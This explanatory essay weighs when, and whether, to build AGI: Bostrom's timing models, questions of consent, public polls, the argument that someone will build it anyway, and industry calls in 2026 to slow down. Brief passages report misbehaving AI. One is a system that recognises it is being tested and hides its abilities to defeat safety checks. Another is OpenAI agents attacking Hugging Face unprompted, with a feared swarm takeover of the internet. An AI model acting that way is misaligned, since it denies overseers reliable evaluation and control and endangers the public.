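Under the same rule, people of different ages would disagree about when to launch. Someone with a 10% chance of dying this year should stop waiting once the risk falls to 50%. A healthy 20-year-old should hold out until the risk is below 1%, or until she is much older. Bostrom accepts that these interests conflict, and argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch because they have less to lose or less time to wait. A society that gives extra weight to its worst-off members would therefore launch sooner.

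He rejects the view that a life is more or less complete at about seventy and that further years add little. That view would push the date back a long way, but he thinks late life seems unappealing mainly because of illness, loneliness and lost abilities, which AGI might relieve. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over by Tsevat and colleagues (1998), in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month out of a year of life for excellent health during the rest of it.

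### How much a distant year counts

The simple model gives a year of life in the 34th century the same value as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, even their own, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At 3% a year, each year counts for about 3% less than the one before.

Discounting future years greatly lowers the break-even risk. At a 3% discount rate, and allowing for the chance of dying in the meantime, the 40 years without AGI are worth about 18 years of life today, and the 1,400 years with it are worth only about 33. The break-even risk falls from 97% to about 44%, and at a 5% rate it falls to about 32%. These are still large risks, but the 97% figure depends mostly on giving full weight to centuries that nobody has ever lived through.

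The waiting times change less. Starting from 50% risk with 10% yearly progress, the best wait is 10.4 years at a discount rate of 1.5%, 11.3 years at 3% and 12.5 years at 5%. How fast safety research works makes a much bigger difference, as these results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show for a 3% discount rate:

| Risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
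|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 29 years | 76 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7.5 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest finite waits occur when research is slow but still useful. If research is very fast, the danger is soon small, and if it achieves nothing, waiting only means more deaths. Nobody knows which row of the table describes the real world, and estimates of today's risk vary enormously, so a reader can find support in the table for launching now, waiting a lifetime or never launching.

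If life after AGI would be far better than life today, discounting can also give people a reason to launch sooner, because every year of delay postpones the improvement.

### Diminishing returns

Bostrom also tests a model in which extra years lose value as a life gets longer. He explains why with the example of a coin toss that would either kill someone now or double their remaining years. Someone who valued every year equally would be indifferent to the toss, but few people would take it. In his main version of the model, the value of a lifespan rises with its length raised to the power 0.74.

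The correction is mild, because a person with those preferences would still accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death to double her remaining years (1 − 2^−0.74 is about 0.40). Many people who refuse the coin toss would surely refuse this too. Without discounting, the break-even risk in the simple model falls only from 97% to 93%. Bostrom took the exponent from health economics research, a reasonable source, but people's answers about ordinary lifespans are weak evidence of how they would value a thousand extra years.

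In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones found that the answer depends almost entirely on a similar assumption. In his basic model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of causing human extinction. Society chooses how long to run the AI before switching it off permanently. The best choice depends on the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

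In Jones's model, if every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, society should run the AI for 40 years, which carries about a one-in-three chance of extinction and makes survivors about 55 times richer. If the benefit of extra consumption falls somewhat faster as people get richer (a curvature parameter of 2 instead of 1), society should stop after four or five years, at a total risk of about 4%. Well-being then has a ceiling that rich societies are already near, so even unlimited wealth would justify a one-off risk of no more than about 14%.

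But Jones also found that people should tolerate much more risk if AI lowers death rates. Someone who already lives well gains almost nothing from buying more, but extra healthy years give them time to enjoy everything else. The case for taking a large risk therefore depends much more on curing ageing than on getting rich. Someone who doubts that AGI would greatly extend life, or thinks that narrower systems could do so, has little reason to accept anything near Bostrom's limits.

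### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks researchers will learn fastest just after AGI becomes possible but before anyone deploys it widely, because they can examine the actual system and use it to help with the research. He expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fairly rapid progress, and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out.

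Each month of pause at that stage improves safety more than a month of pause today. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some scenarios, even speeding up development is worthwhile, to reach the productive period sooner.

This advice depends on tests that can detect danger. In Bostrom's testing model, a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes any one test 80% of the time. Such tests can identify terrible systems but cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) raises the possibility that a sufficiently capable system might recognise that it is being tested and hide what it can do. More access to the system would then give false reassurance,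 and the burst of progress that justifies hurrying might never come.

The plan also needs developers who are able and willing to stop once they have AGI. Whether competition would let them is a separate dispute. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as pushing development into secret military projects or turning into a permanent ban. He writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

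People could also wait much longer for AGI if researchers found an effective treatment for ageing without it. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment, expected within five years, that slows age-related decline by 90%. People could then delay AGI for 50 years at a lower risk of dying than they now face in ten. He calculates how such a breakthrough would change the best date for AGI, but he doesn't estimate how likely one is. When critics pointed this out, he answered that progress on longevity has been slow, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. This omission matters a great deal because people should consider other ways to treat ageing before accepting a high risk of death from AGI.

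### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom had reached a very different conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He argued that, on the impersonal view, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He estimated that the stars in our part of the universe could support so many happy lives that every second of delay in settling space loses more than 100 trillion potential lives. But he pointed out that galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades uses up almost none of that time, whereas extinction loses all of it.

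The arithmetic is simple. If a good future would last a billion years, then ten million years is 1% of it. Giving up 1% of the future for certain costs as much as a one-point rise in the chance of losing everything. (An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects.)

The two papers don't contradict each other. Bostrom had already noted in 2003 that speed matters more to someone who cares only about existing people, because those people are dying. The impersonal view doesn't imply waiting forever either, since something else might destroy humanity first. Suppose other dangers have a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year. If that figure replaces mortality in the simplified rule above, waiting is better until the risk from AGI falls to about 1%. If the risk starts at 50% and shrinks by a tenth of its current level each year, that takes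 about 37 years.

One critic applied the person-affecting calculation to an earlier generation. Suppose people in 1500 had found a potion with a 4% chance of giving them all 1,400 more years and a 96% chance of killing everyone. Under the simple model, they should have drunk it, and then almost certainly nobody alive today would have been born. On a strict person-affecting view, there is nothing wrong with that, because people who never exist are not deprived of anything, but most people would probably think it was very bad.

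Even a modest concern for later generations favors a later launch. In the example where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's exact formula gives people a life expectancy of about 910 years if they launch on the best date for themselves. If they gave up a tenth of that for their successors, they could wait almost 20 years instead of nine, and the chance of extinction at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%.

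### What people want besides more years

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom counts little except how long and how pleasantly people live. People also want their children to have descendants, their culture to survive and the world to continue after they die. These are preferences of people who exist now, so even a person-affecting view could include them. Häggström himself cares about future generations, but Bostrom's calculation gives that concern no weight.

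Bostrom discusses concern for others, but only for people who are already alive. Grandparents might accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, while the grandchildren might want to hurry for their grandparents' sake, and he thinks these preferences roughly cancel out. That may be right about families, but nothing similar offsets a wish for humanity to continue.

It is uncertain how strong that wish is. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber asked people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everyone. Only about 23% thought that going from 80% to everyone was a bigger loss than going from no catastrophe to 80%. When the researchers asked others to assume that humanity would otherwise have a very long and extremely good future, the figure rose to about 77%. Many people seem to care about the distant future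 once they think about it, but they don't often think about it unprompted.

It is also unclear whether most people want to live much longer. In 2013, the Pew Research Center asked 2,012 American adults whether they would choose medical treatments that slowed ageing and let them live to 120 or beyond, and 56% said no while 38% said yes. Some may have imagined decades of frailty, which is not what Bostrom describes, and people often change their minds when death is close. But the result casts some doubt on a model in which an extra thousand years of life outweighs almost everything else.

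In the online discussion, Bostrom agreed that people have preferences his calculation misses. He said he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, and was examining one part of a complicated moral question at a time. He also argued that governments behave more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. That seems true, but it doesn't mean they are indifferent to extinction, since a government can spend little on the 25th century and still regard the end of its country as a catastrophe.

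Häggström is not satisfied by such disclaimers and accuses Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, in which a writer promotes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Here the bold claim is that humanity should hurry, and the modest one is that haste follows from certain assumptions. Bostrom conceded that people may well quote the paper in this way. The criticism is partly fair because, although the paper states its assumptions, even in its subtitle, it also says without qualification that surgery is the right analogy.

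### Who gives consent

A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would probably lengthen the patient's life. By building AGI, a few companies would risk the lives of eight billion people, most of whom nobody has asked.

Häggström illustrates the point with a taxi driver who reaches a rising drawbridge and asks his passengers whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no, though the driver at least asked. The potential benefits of AI are far greater than five minutes, and Bostrom argues that they might justify a far greater risk. But a large benefit doesn't give the driver the right to decide for his passengers.

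People also differ in how much risk they would take. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of human extinction a person would accept for the benefits of AI, and he put his own at about 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be just under half.

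He would not copy the rules of medicine exactly, because if everyone had a veto, as patients do, one person could block any project that affected the whole world. But letting a majority overrule the rest would expose some people to a risk they had not agreed to. He therefore asks for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. In his later essay, Häggström suggests the consent of a solid majority of the world's population as a minimum.

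Supporters of AGI can reply that delay also imposes a risk. A dying patient never agreed to wait for a cure while others debated it, and a healthy majority might vote to leave her without one. This is a serious objection to treating a ban as neutral. It is weaker as a defence of launching AGI without asking people first, because it shows only that dying people should have a say, not that AI companies may speak for them.

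The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes a standard that doesn't require everyone's agreement. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he argues that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Road traffic arguably meets this standard, since almost everyone gains from it and drivers also endanger one another. AGI might meet it if its makers had to share the benefits widely. It would not meet it in the case above, in which nine people in ten bear the risk and gain nothing.

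On the question of consent, Bostrom replied that working out the trade-offs is separate from deciding who should choose, just as a patient makes the final decision but still benefits from knowing the odds. He added that the real outcome will probably come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate. The distinction between the two tasks is sound, but it means that even if his numbers were right, they would only give people a reason to consent, and people would still have to be asked.

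### What the public says

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

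Because the statement requires public buy-in, proof of safety would not be enough if people still didn't want the technology. The statement doesn't specify how large a majority would count as strong, or whether it means the American public or the world's. It also doesn't rule out AGI that falls short of superintelligence.

The institute surveyed 2,000 American adults shortly before it published the statement. Of those surveyed, 64% said that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% favored fast development without regulation. The 64% includes both people who would accept the technology under the right conditions and people who never would. The survey's sponsor wanted tighter limits on AI.

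Other surveys had similar results. YouGov polled 2,344 British adults in January 2025 for ControlAI, another group that campaigns for restrictions, and 60% supported a ban on developing AI smarter than humans. In the spring of 2025, Gallup surveyed more than 3,000 American adults with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which wants the United States to stay ahead in AI, but 80% preferred rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant AI developed more slowly.

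Britain and the United States have about 5% of the world's people, and opinion elsewhere may differ. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents but 39% of Americans said that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks. That question was about existing products, so the answers are poor evidence of what people in either country think about superintelligence.

None of these polls measured what chance of extinction people would accept for a much longer life. Häggström guesses that most would reject even 1%. He may be right, but the poll questions mentioned the danger without the possible benefit, so the answers can't confirm his guess. The polls do show that developers cannot claim to have the public's consent already. Many developers instead defend their work by arguing that if they stopped, someone else would build AGI anyway.

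## The argument that someone will build AGI anyway

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in August 2026 that he did not understand why anyone who expected AI to eliminate most jobs "would rush to build that future", according to Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*. Several of his competitors are building the technology because they think it is coming whether or not they build it, and because they trust themselves with it more than they trust whoever would build it instead.

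### Better us than them

In its strongest form, the argument runs as follows:

1. Someone will build AGI whatever any one developer does.
2. A careful company would build it more safely than a careless one, and a democratic state would use it better than an authoritarian one.
3. If a careful developer takes part, it becomes more likely that a careful one gets there first, or that the others copy its precautions.
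4. Taking part does not add more danger than it removes.
5. Therefore a careful developer should take part.

The conclusion follows if one adds that developers should do whatever most reduces the danger. Amodei has built a company, Anthropic, on this reasoning. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, he wrote that not building AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers" or deprives humanity of its benefits. He wants other companies to copy Anthropic's precautions, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, Amodei (2026) denied that his "Race to the Top" means building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. To encourage this copying, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and he reports that the companies then take more interest in those practices. The only evidence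 for this is his own word, but the mechanism is plausible where skilled staff are scarce.

The hardest part of the argument to establish is whether taking part adds more danger than it removes. Suppose a careful developer that gets to AGI first has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careless one has a 30% chance. If careful developers have a 20% chance of being first, the overall risk is 26% (0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 30%). A new careful company that raises their chance to 50% cuts the risk to 20%. But another competitor may also push everyone to spend less time on testing. If that raises the two risks to 15% and 40%, the overall risk becomes 27.5%, slightly higher than without the new company. These figures are invented, but nobody has good real ones. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

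The industry's history gives some reason to worry about this. Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 partly so that Google would not control AGI alone, and Amodei and several colleagues later left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Both groups expected to be more careful than the company they worried about, and both added a competitor.

Even if every premise is true, the argument gives no reason to think that AGI is good. Someone who thinks a planned motorway through a forest is a mistake may still join the design team to save the oldest trees, if the road is certain to go ahead. Her decision is no evidence in favour of the road. She also has reason to support anything that might stop it, since she joined only because she thought nobody could. Similarly, a developer could accept the argument and still think AGI would be a disaster for humanity.

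### Two kinds of inevitability

People who call AGI inevitable may mean technical inevitability, the idea that general ability appears as developers scale models up. Developers trained early language models only to predict text, but the models could also translate, summarise and write computer code. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, goes further. According to The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI*, he thinks the scientific and technical problems of making AI more capable are "likely solved", and that what remains is know-how, plumbing and experimentation. His main evidence is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, which a mathematician at Anthropic says he found with the company's model Claude. Independent mathematicians reportedly consider the proof almost certainly valid. But mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer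 can check much of the work, so success there may not carry over to other fields.

However, models scale only if people buy the chips, build the data centres and pay for the electricity. Technical inevitability therefore means only that people will get AGI if they keep investing.

Competitive inevitability is the claim that AI companies will keep investing because any company that stopped would lose customers, staff and influence to its rivals. According to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*, Amodei says that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If he is right, closing the leading company might delay AGI by only a few months. Any one of these companies is therefore probably right that it could not prevent AGI by quitting.

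In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever argued that superintelligence gets cheaper to build every year while the number of builders grows, so stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime. Falling costs are a real problem for a permanent ban, which would eventually have to cover far more people than the few companies that can afford to build the most capable models now. They matter less for a pause of a year or two.

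### How the belief can make itself true

The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence* (2023) read OpenAI's post as declaring superintelligence inevitable, and suggested that this could be a self-fulfilling prophecy. A prediction can help bring about its own outcome even if everyone involved is honest.

Suppose three companies would each prefer that nobody built AGI this decade, but each would rather build it than leave it to the other two. Each continues because it expects the others to continue, and all three are right. But if each could see that the others had stopped, all three would stop. AGI will arrive even if any one of these companies stops, but it might not if they all do. The argument seems to show that nothing can be done only if one confuses these two cases.

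Bank runs work much the same way. Depositors who think a bank is sound may still rush to withdraw their money because they expect everyone else to, and together they can ruin the bank. When the United States introduced deposit insurance in the 1930s, runs became much rarer because depositors, though no less selfish than before, had less reason to fear one another's withdrawals.

A guarantee like this would not be enough if one company wanted to build AGI even after all the others had stopped. The others would need a way to make it stop, such as a law. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the developers' real preferences are like those of the three companies, since each developer has a motive to blame the others for its own haste.

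A project started out of fear of a rival can also continue after the rival turns out not to be close. Many physicists joined the American atomic bomb project because they thought Germany was building a bomb. By late 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the project, but almost all his colleagues stayed. The war with Japan was still going on, and they had nearly finished the bomb.

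### Technologies that people held back

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, came into force in 1975. The United States gave up a working arsenal, but it did not rely on those weapons, because germs act slowly, the wind can carry them back to the attacker's own troops, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies.

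The convention had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded a programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, as Meselson and colleagues documented in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994). Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Governments spent years negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

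Someone who thinks AGI is inevitable can reasonably cite the Soviet breach as proof that rivals cheat. But the United States suspected the breach for years without restarting its own offensive programme, so one side's cheating did not force the other to follow.

Human cloning is a clearer case of restraint. Wilmut and colleagues announced the cloned sheep Dolly in 1997, after using 277 reconstructed eggs to get one lamb. Dozens of countries then banned human cloning, but the United Nations passed only a non-binding declaration in 2005, and the United States still has no federal ban. No international body checks compliance, so enforcement depends on national regulators, hospital ethics committees and the likely disgrace of any doctor who tried it. In 2018 researchers in Shanghai announced that they had cloned two monkeys, which suggests that cloning a person is no longer far out of reach,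 but as far as anyone knows, nobody has done it.

People gave up very little by forgoing human cloning, however. It would have let a few of them have a genetically related child, at a high risk of miscarriage and deformity. The ban on editing the genes of embryos was less successful. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke it in 2018 by producing gene-edited babies and went to prison.

The moratorium that preceded the 1975 Asilomar conference is the closest of these cases to what AI developers now propose. In July 1974 Berg and colleagues, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked biologists everywhere to put off some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They were particularly worried about spreading antibiotic resistance or cancer-causing genes to common bacteria. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with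 safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments.

Researchers paused particular experiments for less than a year. Nobody inspected their laboratories, but the field was small, and anyone who broke the pause could hardly have published the results. From 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, could withdraw grants from institutions that broke its version of the rules. Private companies did not depend on those grants and followed the rules voluntarily. By 1978 scientists were making human insulin in bacteria, so the pause did not destroy the field's commercial prospects.

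These cases show that people do not always build whatever they can. They are weaker evidence that people would refrain from building AGI, because in each case those who refrained gave up little. States have occasionally given up things they valued more. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each sent inspectors to the other's bases. But the treaty collapsed in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of violating it.

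### Why AI may be harder to hold back

Companies have a strong financial incentive to develop AI, whereas none ever stood to earn much from cloned babies. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Each improved model is also a product in itself, so developers can earn money at every stage. A developer asked to stop short of AGI would have to give up its next product, and could always argue that this product was not yet AGI.

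AGI's military uses also make agreement harder. Generals doubted the value of biological weapons, but systems that find weaknesses in software or plan operations are obviously useful to them. The same model can serve hospitals and armies, so a state could not give up the military version as cleanly as it could close an anthrax factory.

Verification is easier than for biological weapons in some ways and harder in others. A biological weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine plant, whereas training a leading model takes huge data centres, a great deal of electricity and specialised chips, most of which come from Nvidia. Governments could track those chips, and Amodei supports a bill to do so. It is much harder to see how the chips are being used, because the same data centre can switch from answering customers' questions to helping design a new model within a day. Checking this would require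 inside access, so Amodei wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. That could work in a company that admits them, but it would not reveal a secret government project.

OpenAI has proposed limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that the company's chief scientist admits the measure is hard to compare between laboratories. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code, and the proposal doesn't specify who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limits. The Biological Weapons Convention had similar gaps, and AI companies would have far more to gain by cheating than its signatories did.

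### Developers ask to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei proposed that the whole industry slow the pace at which it makes models more capable. His essay links to an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" and uses the same phrase for his own plan. Under his plan, companies would continue training but take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so.

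Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. Since about the summer, AI had been speeding up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement. Then in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face unprompted. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Now, he argues, even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

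His plan has three steps. First, companies would admit the outside evaluators, as Anthropic promised to do regardless of the others. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that within nine hours the leaders of the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace. Elon Musk's endorsement was the most limited. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public. If he is right, a slowdown might make products safer without delaying AGI.

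The plan is meant to change the conditions that prevent any company from slowing down much by itself, but it keeps the argument that someone will build AGI anyway. In his November essay, Amodei still calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks authoritarian states must not get there first. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants to keep advanced chips from China during any slowdown. On this view, the United States can safely slow down only by as much as it is ahead.

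Restrictions on chips may protect that lead, but they also make Chinese cooperation less likely. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's state-run *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to curb the country's AI development. Amodei needs China to feel constrained enough not to overtake but secure enough to negotiate, and it is not obvious that both are possible at once.

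On 30 November he called for a law that would, among other things, make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones. He also announced that Anthropic was delaying its next big training run by at least six weeks. Hours later OpenAI, in *People must remain in control of the future*, said it would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control, and that it was making safety decisions without knowing what other laboratories were doing. OpenAI's refusal would achieve little if a competitor built the same system a few months later. The company seems to recognise this, since it asks every leading laboratory to make the same commitment.

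### Wang on "lazy thinking"

On 22 November, Wang published the most direct attack on inevitability by a senior developer. He criticised a "particular form of lazy thinking" in the industry, the belief that superintelligence is inevitable and the only problem is making it safe. He argued that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and that avoiding one probably requires the whole industry to leave its "default path", as TheWrap reported.

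He rejects less than this suggests. He begins the same essay by saying that "superintelligence is arriving", and he treats the technical problems as nearly solved. In a follow-up post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he wrote that "this path is not inevitable". He seems to mean that people can still choose what kind of superintelligence they get and how much control they keep, which is compatible with thinking that someone will build it anyway.

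Still, even if AGI is certain to arrive, that does not mean companies must let it improve itself without limits or replace people wherever it can. Wang says that Zuckerberg has asked all laboratories, including Meta, to devote most of their computing power to serving people rather than to self-improvement. He does not say whether Meta is on the default path, and Meta is still trying to build superintelligence.

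### Huang and Trump

Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposes a slowdown. "We should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else," he told CBS News in September, according to The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. He added that Nvidia would never ship an unsafe product. A few weeks earlier he had said that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control, but he has since put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*).

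Huang was answering a question that mentioned competition with China, but his reply does not depend on it. He thinks fast progress is good and the danger small, so he would presumably want to hurry even if nobody else were building AI. Soha's *Jensen Huang bác bỏ thuyết tận thế*, a Vietnamese report of a talk he gave on 14 September, gives his reasons. He distinguishes real engineering faults, which people can investigate and fix, from predictions of doom that he thinks have no scientific basis. He points to earlier alarms that proved wrong, such as the forecast that AI would soon replace radiologists. He also regards recursive self-improvement as a set of familiar methods that stay inside the laboratory, separate from the products customers receive.

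The reminder about failed forecasts is fair, but a wrong forecast about radiologists' jobs is little evidence about whether developers can control their systems. The separation between laboratory and product is a weaker defence, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before there was any product to withhold. Huang does want independent testing similar to a financial audit, which is close to Amodei's first step.

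He also has unusual influence. He resigned from Nvidia on 12 November and returned on 23 November after President Trump pressed the board to reinstate him, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026). Nvidia profits from fast growth in AI, and Anthropic might profit from rules that its smaller competitors would struggle to meet, but these interests don't show that either company's argument is wrong.

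Trump relies much more on competition. He told reporters in September that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He has also argued that slowing down would hand China the advantage, according to TRT Haber's Turkish report *Nvidia CEO'su Huang, yapay zekayı olabildiğince "hızlı" geliştirme çağrısı yaptı*. This argument holds only if the winner would control what it had built, because getting there first would otherwise be no advantage. Trump dismisses the possibility of losing control and says that the only guardrail AI needs is "a strong and smart president" (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart*).

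Trump can also do more than almost anyone else to change the race he describes. As president, he can negotiate with China on behalf of the United States, which no company can do. His government has already taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. At home he prefers voluntary safeguards. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026) reported on 4 December that leading developers and American officials had met to discuss how to carry out a September accord. The companies had promised to appoint internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and they wanted an independent oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027.

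Congress may go further. The Business Times reported that Democratic victories in the November elections had made safety legislation more likely, and some members want much more than Amodei does. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. An American law could bind every developer in the country, which would remove much of the pressure they put on one another, though not the pressure from China. It would not settle what they should build instead, and some critics think general intelligence is the wrong goal no matter how slowly developers pursue it.

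## The argument for aiming at specific benefits rather than generality

Most people who want AGI want it for specific benefits, such as a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, cheap clean power or a patient tutor for every child, and they hope that a general system will supply all of these. Critics reply that developers should aim at these benefits directly. If narrower systems could provide most of them, people would have much less reason to accept the dangers of AGI.

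The critics claim that "AGI" is a bad target for researchers and that general systems would add little to what a collection of narrow ones could do. These claims need separate evidence. The first could be true even if general systems were very useful, and the second could be true even if everyone agreed on what "AGI" meant.

### Six traps

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, which Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 colleagues presented at a major machine-learning conference in 2025, makes the fullest case against the target. It describes six "traps", or obstacles to choosing good research goals, and argues that talk of AGI makes each of them worse. Four of them are fairly simple:

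- Illusion of consensus: people use the same word and assume that they want the same thing. The conflicting verdicts on GPT-6 Astra are an example.
- Supercharging bad science: vague concepts lead to claims that nobody can refute. A researcher whose model links objects to their surroundings may announce that it has "imagination", without testing whether its ability resembles the human one.
- Presuming value-neutrality: researchers treat a choice about values as a technical matter. Deciding which abilities count as intelligence is partly a decision about which abilities are worth having.
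- Normalized exclusion: the people who would live with the technology, and the experts whose fields it is supposed to master, have little say in its goals. Few organisations can afford the computing power, so a handful of companies have the most influence.

The other two, the "goal lottery" and "generality debt", bear more directly on whether AGI is worth wanting.

In a goal lottery, luck or incentives lead people to adopt a goal that has too little merit of its own. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, and press reports in December 2024 said that OpenAI had agreed with Microsoft to count AGI as reached only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Suppose a laboratory could build either a system that writes advertisements or one that finds treatments for sleeping sickness, which mostly affects poor people in rural Africa. The advertising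 system would bring the laboratory closer to AGI under the profit test, even though the treatments would do far more to relieve suffering.

This is a good objection to measuring AGI by profit. But companies that aren't pursuing AGI also prefer customers who can pay, so most of the problem comes from how people fund research. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also give a historical example. For decades most researchers neglected neural networks, while industry invested heavily in expert systems, programs that follow rules written by hand. Neural networks later produced today's general models. This history supports their case for funding several approaches at once, but it gives little reason to avoid generality.

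Developers run up "generality debt" when they rely on a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. The term comes from "technical debt", which software engineers use for a shortcut that creates more work later. A hospital might buy a general assistant because it can "help with anything", without deciding whether it will summarise records, advise on doses or talk to frightened patients. Nobody then tests it properly for any of these tasks or settles who is responsible for a wrong dose. By the time these questions become urgent, the staff depend on the assistant. A company selling a dose calculator would have had to specify the drugs, the patients and the acceptable error before its first sale.

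Hassabis's plan to solve intelligence first and then everything else postpones decisions in the same way but on a much larger scale, because it leaves open which problems matter most and who decides. "Generality" is also ambiguous. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings in machine learning, including handling many tasks, handling many kinds of data and coping with data unlike anything in training. A system can do well in one of these senses and badly in another.

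Generality debt can be worth taking on, though. The makers of early computers left most of the machines' uses undecided, and other people found uses the makers had never imagined. The debt does most harm when a system goes into use before anyone has made and tested the postponed decisions. Developers of a general system could still make and test them one use at a time.

### Better goals or better definitions

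Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state their scientific, engineering and social goals in highly specific terms. They also want the field to pursue many goals by many methods, with computing power spread more evenly among them. They want more people to help choose the goals, including users, experts from other fields, people the technology affects and the workers who label its data.

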